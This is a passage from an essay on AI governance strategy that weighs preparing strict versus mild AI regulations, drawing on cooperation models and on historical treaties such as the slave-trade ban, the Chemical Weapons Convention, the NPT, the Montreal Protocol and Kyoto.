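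The other worry is that demanding the strict rule hurts the mild one's chances of acceptance. tlevin thinks busy policymakers judge proposals by signs of credibility and consensus, so an idea that sounds unreasonable can discredit its supporters' allies. Someone replied that he had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings, and none had complained of radical ideas. He said they disliked visitors who didn't understand why things could not happen. tlevin answered that the two problems are related, since radical proposals are harder to explain and often need complicated procedures, such as creating an agency to license training runs.

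In the running example, this damage could not change the answer. Even if preparing the strict rule destroyed the mild rule's chances, the loss of 6 units would be smaller than the gain of 11. But Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, fears damage to moderate proposals in general. If an organisation had ten proposals like the mild rule, preparing the strict rule would do net harm if it reduced each proposal's chance of acceptance by more than 11 percentage points. Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderates when people see the two as clearly distinct, but he doubts that people would see them that way in AI safety, partly because the same funders may support both.

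Supporters could avoid most of the damage by drafting the strict rule without campaigning for it, but they would lose the benefit of defending it in public. If the draft had no chance of acceptance before an event and a 30 per cent chance after one, it would add 4.5 units, less than half of what full preparation adds.

### Bad rules and deadlines

The calculation assumes that the strict rule would do good, but a badly designed one could do harm. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a short race to dominate a market with AI. In the model, punishing everyone who takes risks can leave society worse off, while punishing only those who break a voluntary pledge avoids the problem. If there were one chance in four that the strict rule would do 100 units of harm instead of good, its expected usefulness would fall to 50, and an organisation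 that had to choose should work on the mild rule. Preparation might lower that risk by leaving time to find faults. The calculation omits this effect, so it may undervalue preparation.

It also treats adoption next year and adoption in ten years as equally good. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) defends New York's RAISE Act, then awaiting the governor's signature, against critics who wanted a better federal law. The bill required developers spending at least $100 million on training to publish safety plans and take appropriate precautions against disasters. He argues that no better law was on offer and that four years is a very long time in AI. This is a good argument against rejecting a mild rule in the hope of something better, but not a reason to stop preparing a strict one.

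A short deadline can also favour the strict rule, because there may be no time to build on small wins. tlevin accepts that it would then be better to take a "2% shot" at the policy that would actually work. In the running example, however, a 2 per cent chance of 100 units has an expected value of 2 units, compared with 6 for the mild rule. The 2 per cent chance is the better choice only if the mild rule would be worth less than about 3 units once in force.

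Credibility is harder to quantify than staff time. Staff who spend a year on one rule can move to another, but if an organisation predicts a warning event every year, people may not listen when one happens.

### LaCroix and Mohseni's model of cooperation

The chances of adoption used so far are guesses about what companies and states will do. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) tries to explain when people will cooperate with an agreement on AI. It uses an evolutionary model, in which successful behaviour spreads because others copy it. The model covers voluntary norms, such as codes of ethics, and does not include penalties.

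The simulated population has 100 members, who might be researchers or states, in groups of up to 20. Everyone starts with the same endowment and either follows a proposed norm or ignores it. Those who follow it give up a fixed share of their endowment. If enough members of a group follow the norm, the group is safe. Otherwise, there is some risk that every member loses a share of their endowment, including those who followed the norm. The model uses the risk and the size of the loss as members perceive them, which may differ from the true values.

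In the payoff equations, a member who follows the norm keeps the endowment minus the cost of following it if the group reaches its threshold. If the group falls short, the member also loses, on average, the perceived risk multiplied by the perceived loss. A member who ignores the norm has the same payoff in each case, but without the cost subtracted. Those who ignore the norm therefore do better than those who follow it in the same group, although everyone may do better if enough people follow it.

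At each step, one randomly chosen member compares payoffs with another and may copy that member's behaviour. The higher the other member's payoff, the more likely this is. Members also occasionally switch behaviour at random. LaCroix and Mohseni calculate how much time the population spends at each level of cooperation in the long run. With some settings nearly everyone ignores the norm, and with others the population keeps a stable mix of behaviours. It rarely settles near full cooperation.

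Cooperation does better when the cost is lower, the expected loss is greater and groups are smaller. Group size matters because one member's choice protects the group only if it takes the group over the threshold. Suppose half the population follows the norm and each group needs a majority. A member's choice is decisive half the time in a group of three, but only about 19 per cent of the time in a group of 19. If the expected loss is half the endowment, following the norm saves a member an average of 25 per cent of the endowment in the small group and about 9 per cent in the large one. If following the norm costs 10 per cent of the endowment, the average saving exceeds the cost only in the small group.

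LaCroix and Mohseni advise drafters to keep costs low, to start with small bodies such as individual laboratories, and to let members join voluntarily. They also warn against bundling demands, because a party is never more likely to accept a package than its least acceptable part. If a company had an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting each of three demands, it would have only a 51 per cent chance of accepting all three. This point comes from elementary probability, not from the simulations, and it ignores bargaining between the parties. But some demands do little good alone, perhaps including audits without any power to act on the results.

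The model supports mild rules less than this advice suggests, because a rule's prospects depend on its cost relative to the loss that cooperation prevents. A rule that costs five times as much as another but prevents ten times the loss has the better prospects, provided that members perceive the danger correctly. LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, but their model leaves out the credibility that campaigners would lose if people discovered the exaggeration.

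The advice about small groups is harder to apply to frontier AI. In the model, only the group that fails suffers the loss, so a careful laboratory is safe from a careless one elsewhere, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm both. The model also has no penalties. A reliable fine larger than the cost of compliance would make following the norm the better choice whatever others did, so the model is little help in judging the prospects of a strict rule that a legislature has already made binding.

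### What an idealised model can show

Changing a model's assumptions can change its conclusions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Unlike the members in LaCroix and Mohseni's model, each firm watches its rival and can respond.

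The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, they can limit development to the pace of safety research without government enforcement, and racing regardless of what the other does no longer makes sense. Between these levels, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced immediately, even though two evenly matched firms would both earn more by slowing down together. Having only two firms is therefore not enough to produce restraint.

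Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In part of the middle range, restraint lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. A mild rule requiring firms to disclose their internal capabilities promptly could then make restraint possible without the strict rule. The expected-value calculation leaves out this benefit because it gave the mild rule a fixed worth of 10.

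Models like these can reveal that an argument depends on an unstated premise. Someone who drops the strict rule because it has a 5 per cent chance today is assuming, among other things, that preparation would make little difference later. But no model can establish how large that difference would be, and LaCroix and Mohseni describe their results as tentative hypotheses to combine with evidence and experiments. The best evidence on whether early drafting and advocacy raise a rule's chances is the record of rules that states once refused.

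## International rules that were refused and later accepted

Supporters of strict AI rules sometimes point to international rules that powerful states or companies refused at first. Four well-known examples are the bans on the slave trade and on chemical weapons, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The main holdouts eventually accepted all four. The cases differ in how long acceptance took, how much of the original rule survived, and whether moral argument contributed much to acceptance.

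### How norms spread

The best-known account of how states come to accept such rules is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998). It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. In their account, norms start with campaigners, called norm entrepreneurs. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later promoted the first Geneva Convention, which protects wounded soldiers and medical staff. Campaigners persuade a few governments, usually with the help of movements inside each country. Once enough states have adopted the norm to reach a tipping point, a norm cascade begins, in which other states adopt it quickly, often without any demand from their own citizens. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

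In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, governments join a norm cascade because they want to look legitimate, fit in and win esteem, and diplomatic pressure and material incentives reinforce those motives. They suggest that norms rarely tip before a third of all states have adopted them. Twenty states, about a third of the total, gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The ban on land mines spread much faster. About 60 states supported it in May 1997, and by their count 124 had taken up the treaty by December.

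They add that some states are critical, meaning that the norm's aim would be compromised without them. For a ban on land mines, a country that makes them is critical. The United States refused the land mine treaty, but other states still adopted the norm quickly, so a norm can spread without every critical state.

Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has explained why norms reach a tipping point or found a way to predict it, and that many norms never reach one. Their theory is therefore much easier to apply to a campaign that has ended than to one still under way.

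### The slave trade

Until the 1780s, according to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*, abolishing the Atlantic slave trade was an "eccentric and extreme" idea. British campaigners then built a mass movement, and Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* reports that petitions in 1791 and 1792 carried about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the country's adult men. Parliament rejected a series of motions before it banned the British trade in 1807. In the fifteen years before the ban, British ships had carried just over half of all the slaves transported.

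The campaigners expected other countries to follow, but the other maritime powers would not accept an effective ban on the slave trade. The peace treaty of 1814 allowed France five more years of trading. Eight powers condemned the trade at the Congress of Vienna in February 1815, but, as *Vienna and the abolition of the slave trade* (Oxford University Press, 2015) explains, they promised little beyond further negotiation.

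Most of the slave-trading states soon agreed in principle to stop, but they continued to refuse enforcement. Britain wanted a right of mutual search, which would let each country's warships search merchant ships flying the other's flag. Other governments saw this as an infringement of their sovereignty, and some suspected that Britain wanted control of the seas. Their refusal limited what Britain could do in 1822, when its navy captured two Spanish and three French slave ships off what is now Nigeria. Under an 1817 treaty with Spain, a mixed court of British and Spanish officials freed the people on the Spanish ships, but France had signed no such treaty. Slave traders could also escape by changing flags. Ships carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic in each decade from 1811 to 1850, compared with about 771,000 in the 1790s.

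Britain responded with bribes, bargaining and force. Spain accepted a stronger treaty in 1835. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, after which Brazil began to enforce its own ban. The United States agreed to mutual search in 1862, during its civil war, and Cuba banned further slave imports in 1867, 60 years after the British act. In 1926 the League of Nations' Slavery Convention committed its members to suppressing the slave trade and to abolishing slavery itself, although only "progressively".

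The ban on the slave trade therefore survived in full, but some of the institutions that enforced it did not. The mixed courts freed almost 80,000 people. According to the naval history site pdavis.nl, they tried few cases after 1845, and governments closed them in the 1870s.

Britain's material interests do not explain its persistence in the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign and that it cost 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. Only 0.05 percentage points went on the navy, diplomacy and courts. Most of the rest is the estimated value of the trade and cheap sugar that Britain gave up, so the total depends on a guess about how the economy would have developed without the campaign. But Kaufmann and Pape find no material gain large enough to offset even a much smaller loss.

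They attribute the policy to religion and party politics. The movement's core was Protestants outside the Church of England, who feared that God would punish the nation for slavery. They were never a majority, but from the 1830s they often held the balance between two closely matched parties, and governments found it safer to go along with them. In 1807, when few of these Protestants could vote, the ban had appealed to conservatives because it let them show that they were listening to the public. Its costs fell mostly overseas, whereas wider voting rights would have threatened conservatives' own power. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of the parliamentary votes on ending the naval patrols, which found that members voted to keep the patrols mainly because they opposed the trade on principle. The two findings are compatible, since moral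 conviction can explain how members voted while the balance of the parties explains why governments listened.

Moral persuasion across borders did much less than coercion to end the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape argue that abolition's association with revolutionary France delayed the British movement by more than ten years, and that British pressure made French abolitionists look unpatriotic. They credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade, and French and American decisions to stop importing slaves with the rest. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) gives more weight to ideas and describes an international consensus against slavery that grew from the mid-1840s. That consensus may have made coercion easier to justify, but Brazil gave way only when British warships were in its harbours.

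Expectations also played a part. In 1792, before Britain did so, Denmark decided to end its slave trade, partly because its officials expected Britain and France to abolish theirs soon and then put pressure on smaller countries. The officials were wrong about France and expected Britain to act sooner than it did, but their forecast still helped change Danish policy.

### Chemical weapons

In 1922 the US Senate approved a treaty against poison gas without a dissenting vote. The treaty also restricted submarines, and it never came into force because France objected to those restrictions. The case fits LaCroix and Mohseni's warning against bundling demands.

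The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war but allowed states to make and store them. Many members reserved the right to retaliate and considered themselves bound only towards other members, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, whose members give up chemical weapons and promise "never under any circumstances" to use them, whatever other states do.

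The United States had sought a ban on gas warfare at Geneva but did not ratify the protocol for fifty years. NTI, which works on nuclear and other weapons threats, attributes the failure to ratify to lobbying by the chemical industry and the Army's Chemical Warfare Service. Veterans' organisations and the American Chemical Society also opposed it. EBSCO, a reference publisher, reports that opponents often cited a statistic that a quarter of soldiers hit by artillery shells had died, compared with 3 per cent of gas casualties. Supporters withdrew the protocol from the Senate floor because they expected to lose the vote.

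American opinion shifted during the Vietnam War, when other governments accused the United States of breaking the protocol by using tear gas and herbicides. President Nixon resubmitted the protocol in 1970 on the understanding that it covered neither substance, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War*. Senators on the Foreign Relations Committee disliked that interpretation and did not act on the protocol. In December 1974 the Ford administration kept the interpretation but gave up most first uses of tear gas and herbicides as a matter of policy. The Senate approved the protocol unanimously six days later. Its text had not changed since 1925, and the compromise did not settle whether it covered the two substances.

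By then most countries had long observed the ban on gas warfare, including some that had not accepted it. In 1943 President Roosevelt said that the "general opinion of civilized mankind" had outlawed gas, and that the United States would use it only if its enemies did so first. This suggests that the norm had some influence, though fear of retaliation probably had more. Italy, a party to the Geneva Protocol, used gas in the 1930s against Ethiopia, which could not retaliate with gas, whereas the main powers in the Second World War held large stocks and did not use them against each other.

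The later negotiations are the closest parallel to the strict rule for AI. In April 1984 the United States proposed a complete ban on chemical weapons, with international inspections that no government could refuse. The Soviet Union immediately dismissed the draft, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. That July, a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes* (1984), carried a warning that a treaty might be further away than a year earlier. Many analysts thought the inspections could not be agreed on and that Washington had demanded them to prevent any agreement. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987), some officials had championed the demand, fully confident that Moscow would refuse.

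Moscow then accepted inspections of weapons plants in January 1986, inspections of the chemical industry that November, and short-notice inspections without a right of refusal in August 1987. It changed its position because Mikhail Gorbachev's government, in power since 1985, was far more willing to let foreigners in, not because inspection technology had suddenly improved. Iraq's use of gas against Iran had also made the spread of chemical weapons look more dangerous, and major chemical companies, whose predecessors had fought the 1925 protocol, indicated their support.

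The draft had remained under consideration throughout, and the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical Weapons Fact Sheet* (1988) still called it the basis for negotiations. But Soviet acceptance alarmed the American military and intelligence agencies, which had their own secrets to protect. Washington later dropped its demand for inspections at any time and in any place. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, says that this concession and a promise not to retaliate with chemical weapons helped speed up the talks. Negotiators agreed on a final text in August 1992. It required states to destroy all stocks within ten years and kept both routine and short-notice inspections, as the Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Accord Reached on Chemical Arms Draft Treaty* (1992) reported. Most of a proposal that many had considered impossible therefore survived,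 and the United States, which had sponsored it, weakened part of the rest.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT opened for signature in 1968. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons, but must not help anyone else acquire them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology.

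France and China had tested nuclear weapons in 1960 and 1964, so the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty would have let them keep their arsenals. Both still refused to join. China denounced the treaty as a way to preserve the superpowers' dominance. France would not sign but said it would behave as though it had. Both joined in 1992 on the same terms they had refused.

By then the Cold War had ended, and inspectors in Iraq had found a secret weapons programme after the Gulf War of 1991, which made the spread of nuclear weapons a more pressing concern for every nuclear power. China also wanted to repair its reputation after its army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, a motive that fits Finnemore and Sikkink's account of legitimacy. Better verification cannot explain the change, because nuclear states do not have to accept full inspections. Joining also required few changes, particularly from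 France, which had already promised to follow the rules. Because only two countries are involved and they joined within five months of each other, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date made it easier for France and China to join late, because they could do so as recognised nuclear powers. India first tested a device in 1974, after the cutoff, so it could have joined only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined. A rule is more likely to gain acceptance if states that refuse it now can join later without having to admit they were wrong.

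*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, contrasts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that agreement became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On this view, persuasion was secondary, and the two governments signed once the treaty served their interests. Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a shared understanding of the benefits of restraint.

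### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, and other producers replied that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The European Community, home to several other large producers, resisted deeper international cuts. In 1985 governments could agree only on a convention to cooperate in research.

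In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs in 1986. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, though the United States had sought eventual cuts of about 95 per cent. In 1990 they agreed to end production altogether by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. The treaty came 13 years after the first warning, and the final rule was stricter than the cuts the United States had failed to get in 1987.

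Regulation created the demand for CFC substitutes, although people often attribute the success of the CFC rules to cheap substitutes that were already available. DuPont had cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s because it saw no market for them, and it stepped up the work again when regulation began to look likely. The first substitutes cost more than CFCs. DuPont stood to gain from a market in which its rivals also had to switch. American producers already faced rules at home, which gave them a further reason to want foreign producers under the same limits.

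The scientific evidence mattered too, but governments signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone losses. Other countries had material reasons to join, because members restricted CFC trade with countries outside the treaty and a fund created in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for the change. China and India joined soon afterwards.

A firm that stopped making CFCs could sell the replacement to the same customers, but if an auditor stopped an AI company from training a more powerful system, the company might have nothing comparable to sell, unless customers were content with its existing systems or with specialised ones.

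### Did these rules reach a tipping point?

The Geneva Protocol is a good test because the State Department's history gives the date each member joined, though it leaves out states that no longer exist. The protocol had 15 members at the end of 1929 and 26 a year later, so it passed Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third mark in 1930. Their theory predicts a cascade after that point, but the pace fell from 11 new members in 1930 to five in 1931 and three in 1932. The total reached 40 in 1936, and only three more states joined before 1960. Some slowdown was inevitable, since about two-thirds of the world's states were members by 1936. But the holdouts included the United States and Japan, and for decades they faced no effective pressure from the number of states that had joined.

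Another 40 states joined the Geneva Protocol in a second wave from 1966 to 1971. This wave looks more like a cascade, although many of these states had only recently become independent, and the dispute over Vietnam had led the United Nations to invite all countries to join. The wave may have had some effect on US policy. In December 1969 the General Assembly voted 80 to 3 to condemn all use of chemical weapons in international conflicts as illegal, and the United States was one of the three. Three weeks before the vote, during the debate, Nixon had announced that he would send the protocol back to the Senate.

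The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the theory better in one respect. It came into force in 1970 after 43 states had ratified it, roughly a third of all states at the time, and about 140 had joined by 1990. Most of the new members had no prospect of building a bomb. France and China, which had nuclear weapons and could sell the technology, stayed out until 1992.

For the Montreal Protocol, the number of members mattered much less than their share of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The treaty needed only 11 ratifications to come into force, but those states had to account for at least two-thirds of that consumption. Most European governments supported ending the slave trade, but their support made little difference while traders could still use the flags of governments that refused to allow searches.

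The one-third figure is therefore a poor guide to when important refusers will accept a rule. The idea of a critical state is a better guide, but partly by definition, since critical states are those without which a ban cannot achieve its aim. A treaty on frontier AI could have the support of a third of the world's states and still have very little effect on training if the United States and China were not among them.

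Finnemore and Sikkink also cite a claim that norms against bodily harm to vulnerable people spread well, especially when there is a short chain of causes between the act and the injury. Slavery and poison gas fit this description, though one scholar they cite objects that gas is no more terrible than other weapons that states still allow. Ozone depletion does not fit, because someone who used a spray can might contribute only very slightly, and years later, to a stranger's skin cancer. In that respect the Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for rules against AI catastrophe, which also rest on forecasts and a long chain of causes.

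### Did keeping the strict proposal alive help?

The chemical weapons talks provide the best evidence that drafting a rule before the other side will accept it can help later. The Americans had already written a detailed inspection scheme, so negotiators had a text to work from when Soviet policy changed. The draft probably sped up agreement, but it is hard to argue that it caused the change in Moscow, since Gorbachev's government might well have accepted inspections without it. The episode is also a warning that a government can propose a strict rule because it expects a refusal, and may back away from the rule once the other side accepts.

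British abolitionists had a more direct effect. They repeatedly brought their proposal back to Parliament, and Kaufmann and Pape argue that the campaigners' religious convictions prevented them from conceding anything on slavery. Politicians who wanted credit with the public therefore had to accept abolition itself. But the campaigners did limit their first target to the slave trade, hoping that slavery in the colonies would die out without new captives. In 1806 their allies also won a partial ban, covering the trade to recently captured colonies, by presenting it as a wartime measure against France.

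The Geneva Protocol sat before the US Senate for about twenty years without a vote, and President Truman withdrew it in 1947. Nixon could still resubmit it two decades later because other countries had kept the treaty in force. Similarly, France and China could join the NPT in 1992 without negotiating anything. Once a strict rule is a working treaty, its supporters do not have to persuade all the holdouts at once.

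Under the Montreal Protocol, a mild rule made the strict one easier to adopt. Governments had to review the science regularly, and a large majority of them could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without each country ratifying the change. This is a counterexample to the claim that weak rules crowd out strong ones. A legislature that can pass only the mild rule for AI audits could likewise include a review date and a simple procedure for making the rule stricter. In both Montreal and Westminster, the mild measure and the strict aim went together, so neither case supports working on only one of them.

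### What four successes cannot prove

These four rules are famous because they succeeded. Their histories would read the same, with persistent supporters and critics who called them unrealistic, whether campaigners had proposed five strict international rules or 100. Estimating the chance that a refused rule will later be accepted requires counting the failures too, including proposals that nobody remembers. Finnemore and Sikkink mention one failure, the temperance movement, which shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage but never reached a tipping point.

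Kaufmann and Pape also rely on a single case. They chose the British campaign because it was the most expensive international moral effort they could find, and they acknowledge that a theory built on one case needs testing on others. Their finding that religion and a close party balance were decisive may be true only of Britain.

The longer we are willing to wait, and the more changes we allow in a refused rule, the more likely we are to count it as eventually accepted. For example, we can count the Chemical Weapons Convention as the last step in an effort that began with the Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907, or as a new treaty that took eight years from the American draft.

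The cases disprove the claim that a refusal by powerful states or companies is always permanent, but they cannot show whether the strict rule for AI has a 5 or a 50 per cent chance of adoption.

### The time available

The intervals between refusal and acceptance were mostly long.

| Rule | Starting point | Acceptance | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | British act, 1807 | Cuba bans imports, 1867 | 60 |
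| Ban on using chemical weapons | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | United States ratifies, 1975 | 50 |
| Unrefusable chemical inspections | American draft, 1984 | Soviet Union agrees, 1987 | 3 |
| NPT | Opens for signature, 1968 | France and China join, 1992 | 24 |
| Limits on CFCs | Scientific warning, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |

The change that took three years came after a new leader took power in Moscow, and negotiators needed five more years to finish the treaty. These figures do not measure how fast governments can move, since for much of the time nobody was trying very hard. The Baruch Plan reached the United Nations less than a year after the first use of the atomic bomb. Hatz reports that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. Governments did not adopt these ideas, and the Cold War soon ended the discussion.

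Some supporters of strict AI rules accept that establishing them will be slow. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement under which only countries that met international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. He notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and thinks his proposed institutions might take years or decades, though he expects each step to create pressure for the next. His plan assumes that frontier systems will keep needing huge, visible concentrations of chips, and he says it would be much less compelling if better algorithms changed this.

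That assumption becomes riskier the longer states take to agree. Thirteen years passed between the first ozone warning and the Montreal Protocol. If algorithms kept improving for that long at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a given capability would need less than a millionth of the computation. Slave ships were no easier to hide in 1860 than in 1820, and CFC factories did not get smaller during the ozone negotiations. But a limit on AI training that inspectors could enforce when it was first proposed might be unenforceable by the time governments agreed to it.

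## International rules that stayed contested or were weakened

Five other well-known attempts at international rules were less successful than the bans on the slave trade and chemical weapons, the non-proliferation treaty and the Montreal Protocol. Governments rejected a plan to control atomic energy and abandoned a treaty on battleships after 14 years. They rewrote rules on seabed mining and greenhouse gases to satisfy countries that objected. A treaty banning landmines went ahead without the largest military powers, and several members have since left it. The cases differ in who refused, what supporters conceded and what they got in return.

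### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines. The committee unanimously rejected a system based on inspection because it thought inspectors could not provide security while nations remained rivals (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*).

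Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations that June, made it stricter by adding penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, so the Soviet Union, which had no bomb, would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviets proposed instead that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and set up controls later. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, so the vote had no effect.

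Neither government conceded on the veto or the order of steps, so nobody knows whether a concession would have helped. Stalin was already building a bomb and might have refused any plan. Hatz cites a history of the episode by Zaidi and Dafoe, who blame the failure on Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American political manoeuvring. Truman also saw little need to hurry. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build a bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had argued that it soon would. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

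The Soviet Union objected that the plan would lock in American dominance. China could make the same complaint about the strict rule if it let American developers keep the powerful models they had already trained but stopped Chinese developers from reaching that level. Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that a country has more reason to limit a race when it does not know whether it will win, so limits should be easier to agree on before anyone is far ahead. By 1946 it was too late for that, because the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was determined to get it.

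### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States, Britain and Japan kept building battleships after the First World War. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed deep cuts and, according to EBSCO's *Washington Disarmament Conference*, a ten-year halt to new battleships. The treaty that followed in February 1922 limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). EBSCO lists the limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty also limited each ship to 35,000 tons and restricted its guns.

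Leicht uses this treaty to argue that agreements follow pressure. In Leicht's account, reasonable argument had failed to stop the naval race, and a deal became possible only when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. Cost mattered in Japan too. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* says that moderates feared for the Japanese economy and that the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought a smaller Japanese fleet was worth accepting if the American fleet also shrank.

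But a government can go on paying for an arms race for years. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that Congress, in line with public opinion, voted overwhelmingly for a resolution demanding cuts, and that this forced President Harding to call the conference. Harding strongly wanted to finish six battle cruisers. So the cost created the opportunity, but voters and legislators who wanted disarmament had to use it, and Leicht's account leaves them out.

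Japan had wanted a fleet 70 per cent as large as the American one and settled for 60 per cent. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. France refused limits on submarines, and the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers or destroyers either, so the navies began to compete in building cruisers. The reference article *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty* explains that a 1930 treaty extended the ratios to all three types of vessel, but only for the United States, Britain and Japan.

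Japan formally renounced the Washington treaty in December 1934, and further talks failed because Japan insisted on parity. By 1938 it refused to say whether its new battleships were within the size limit, and the other powers gave up on limits too. The concessions had secured about 14 years of limits on battleships. A fixed ratio lasts only as long as the country with the smaller share accepts it, and the Japanese moderates who had accepted it lost power in the 1930s. A treaty that gave China a fixed fraction of American computing power could fail in the same way.

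### Mining the deep seabed

In the 1970s, companies hoped to collect metal-rich nodules from the deep ocean floor. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind" and created an International Seabed Authority to license mining there. Developing countries, which were in the majority, secured limits on production, the creation of an international mining company, and a requirement that private miners share their technology with that company. The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany refused to sign it.

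By late 1993 the convention had enough ratifications to come into force, but nearly all were from developing countries. Governments therefore rewrote the mining rules in 1994. They dropped the production limits and the compulsory sharing of technology, and no longer required members to finance the international mining company. They also gave industrial states enough votes on the Authority's council to block decisions, and reserved a seat for the United States. Germany, Japan, France, Britain and Russia joined within a few years. President Clinton sent the package to the Senate in 1994, but the Senate has never voted on it.

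Almost every holdout accepted the rewrite, but the country that had objected most did not. In exchange, developing countries gave up most of what they had gained in 1982, though they kept the principle of common ownership and the Authority itself. The concession may have seemed small at the time, because metal prices had fallen and nobody was close to mining.

The absence of the United States now matters more. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026) reports that a new rule under a 1980 American law merges the reviews for exploration and commercial recovery. The Metals Company expects a decision on its exploration licence and recovery permit by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company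 Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups have sued over an earlier step in the process. The Authority has still not adopted rules for commercial mining.

A country that has not joined a treaty may still be bound by some of its duties. The law firm Perkins Coie notes in *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) that the United States has treated the convention as a statement of customary law, meaning practices that states regard as binding even without a treaty. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that the duties to prevent pollution and assess environmental damage in advance bind the United States as customary law, whatever the status of the mining rules. If so, a widely accepted AI treaty might in time create some duties for countries that refused it, although enforcing them against a great power would be difficult.

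### From Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions, averaging about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. It set none for developing countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any agreement with that exemption. President Clinton signed the protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011. The countries that stayed in mostly complied, some by buying credits and others because their communist-era industry had collapsed before the protocol existed. Global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

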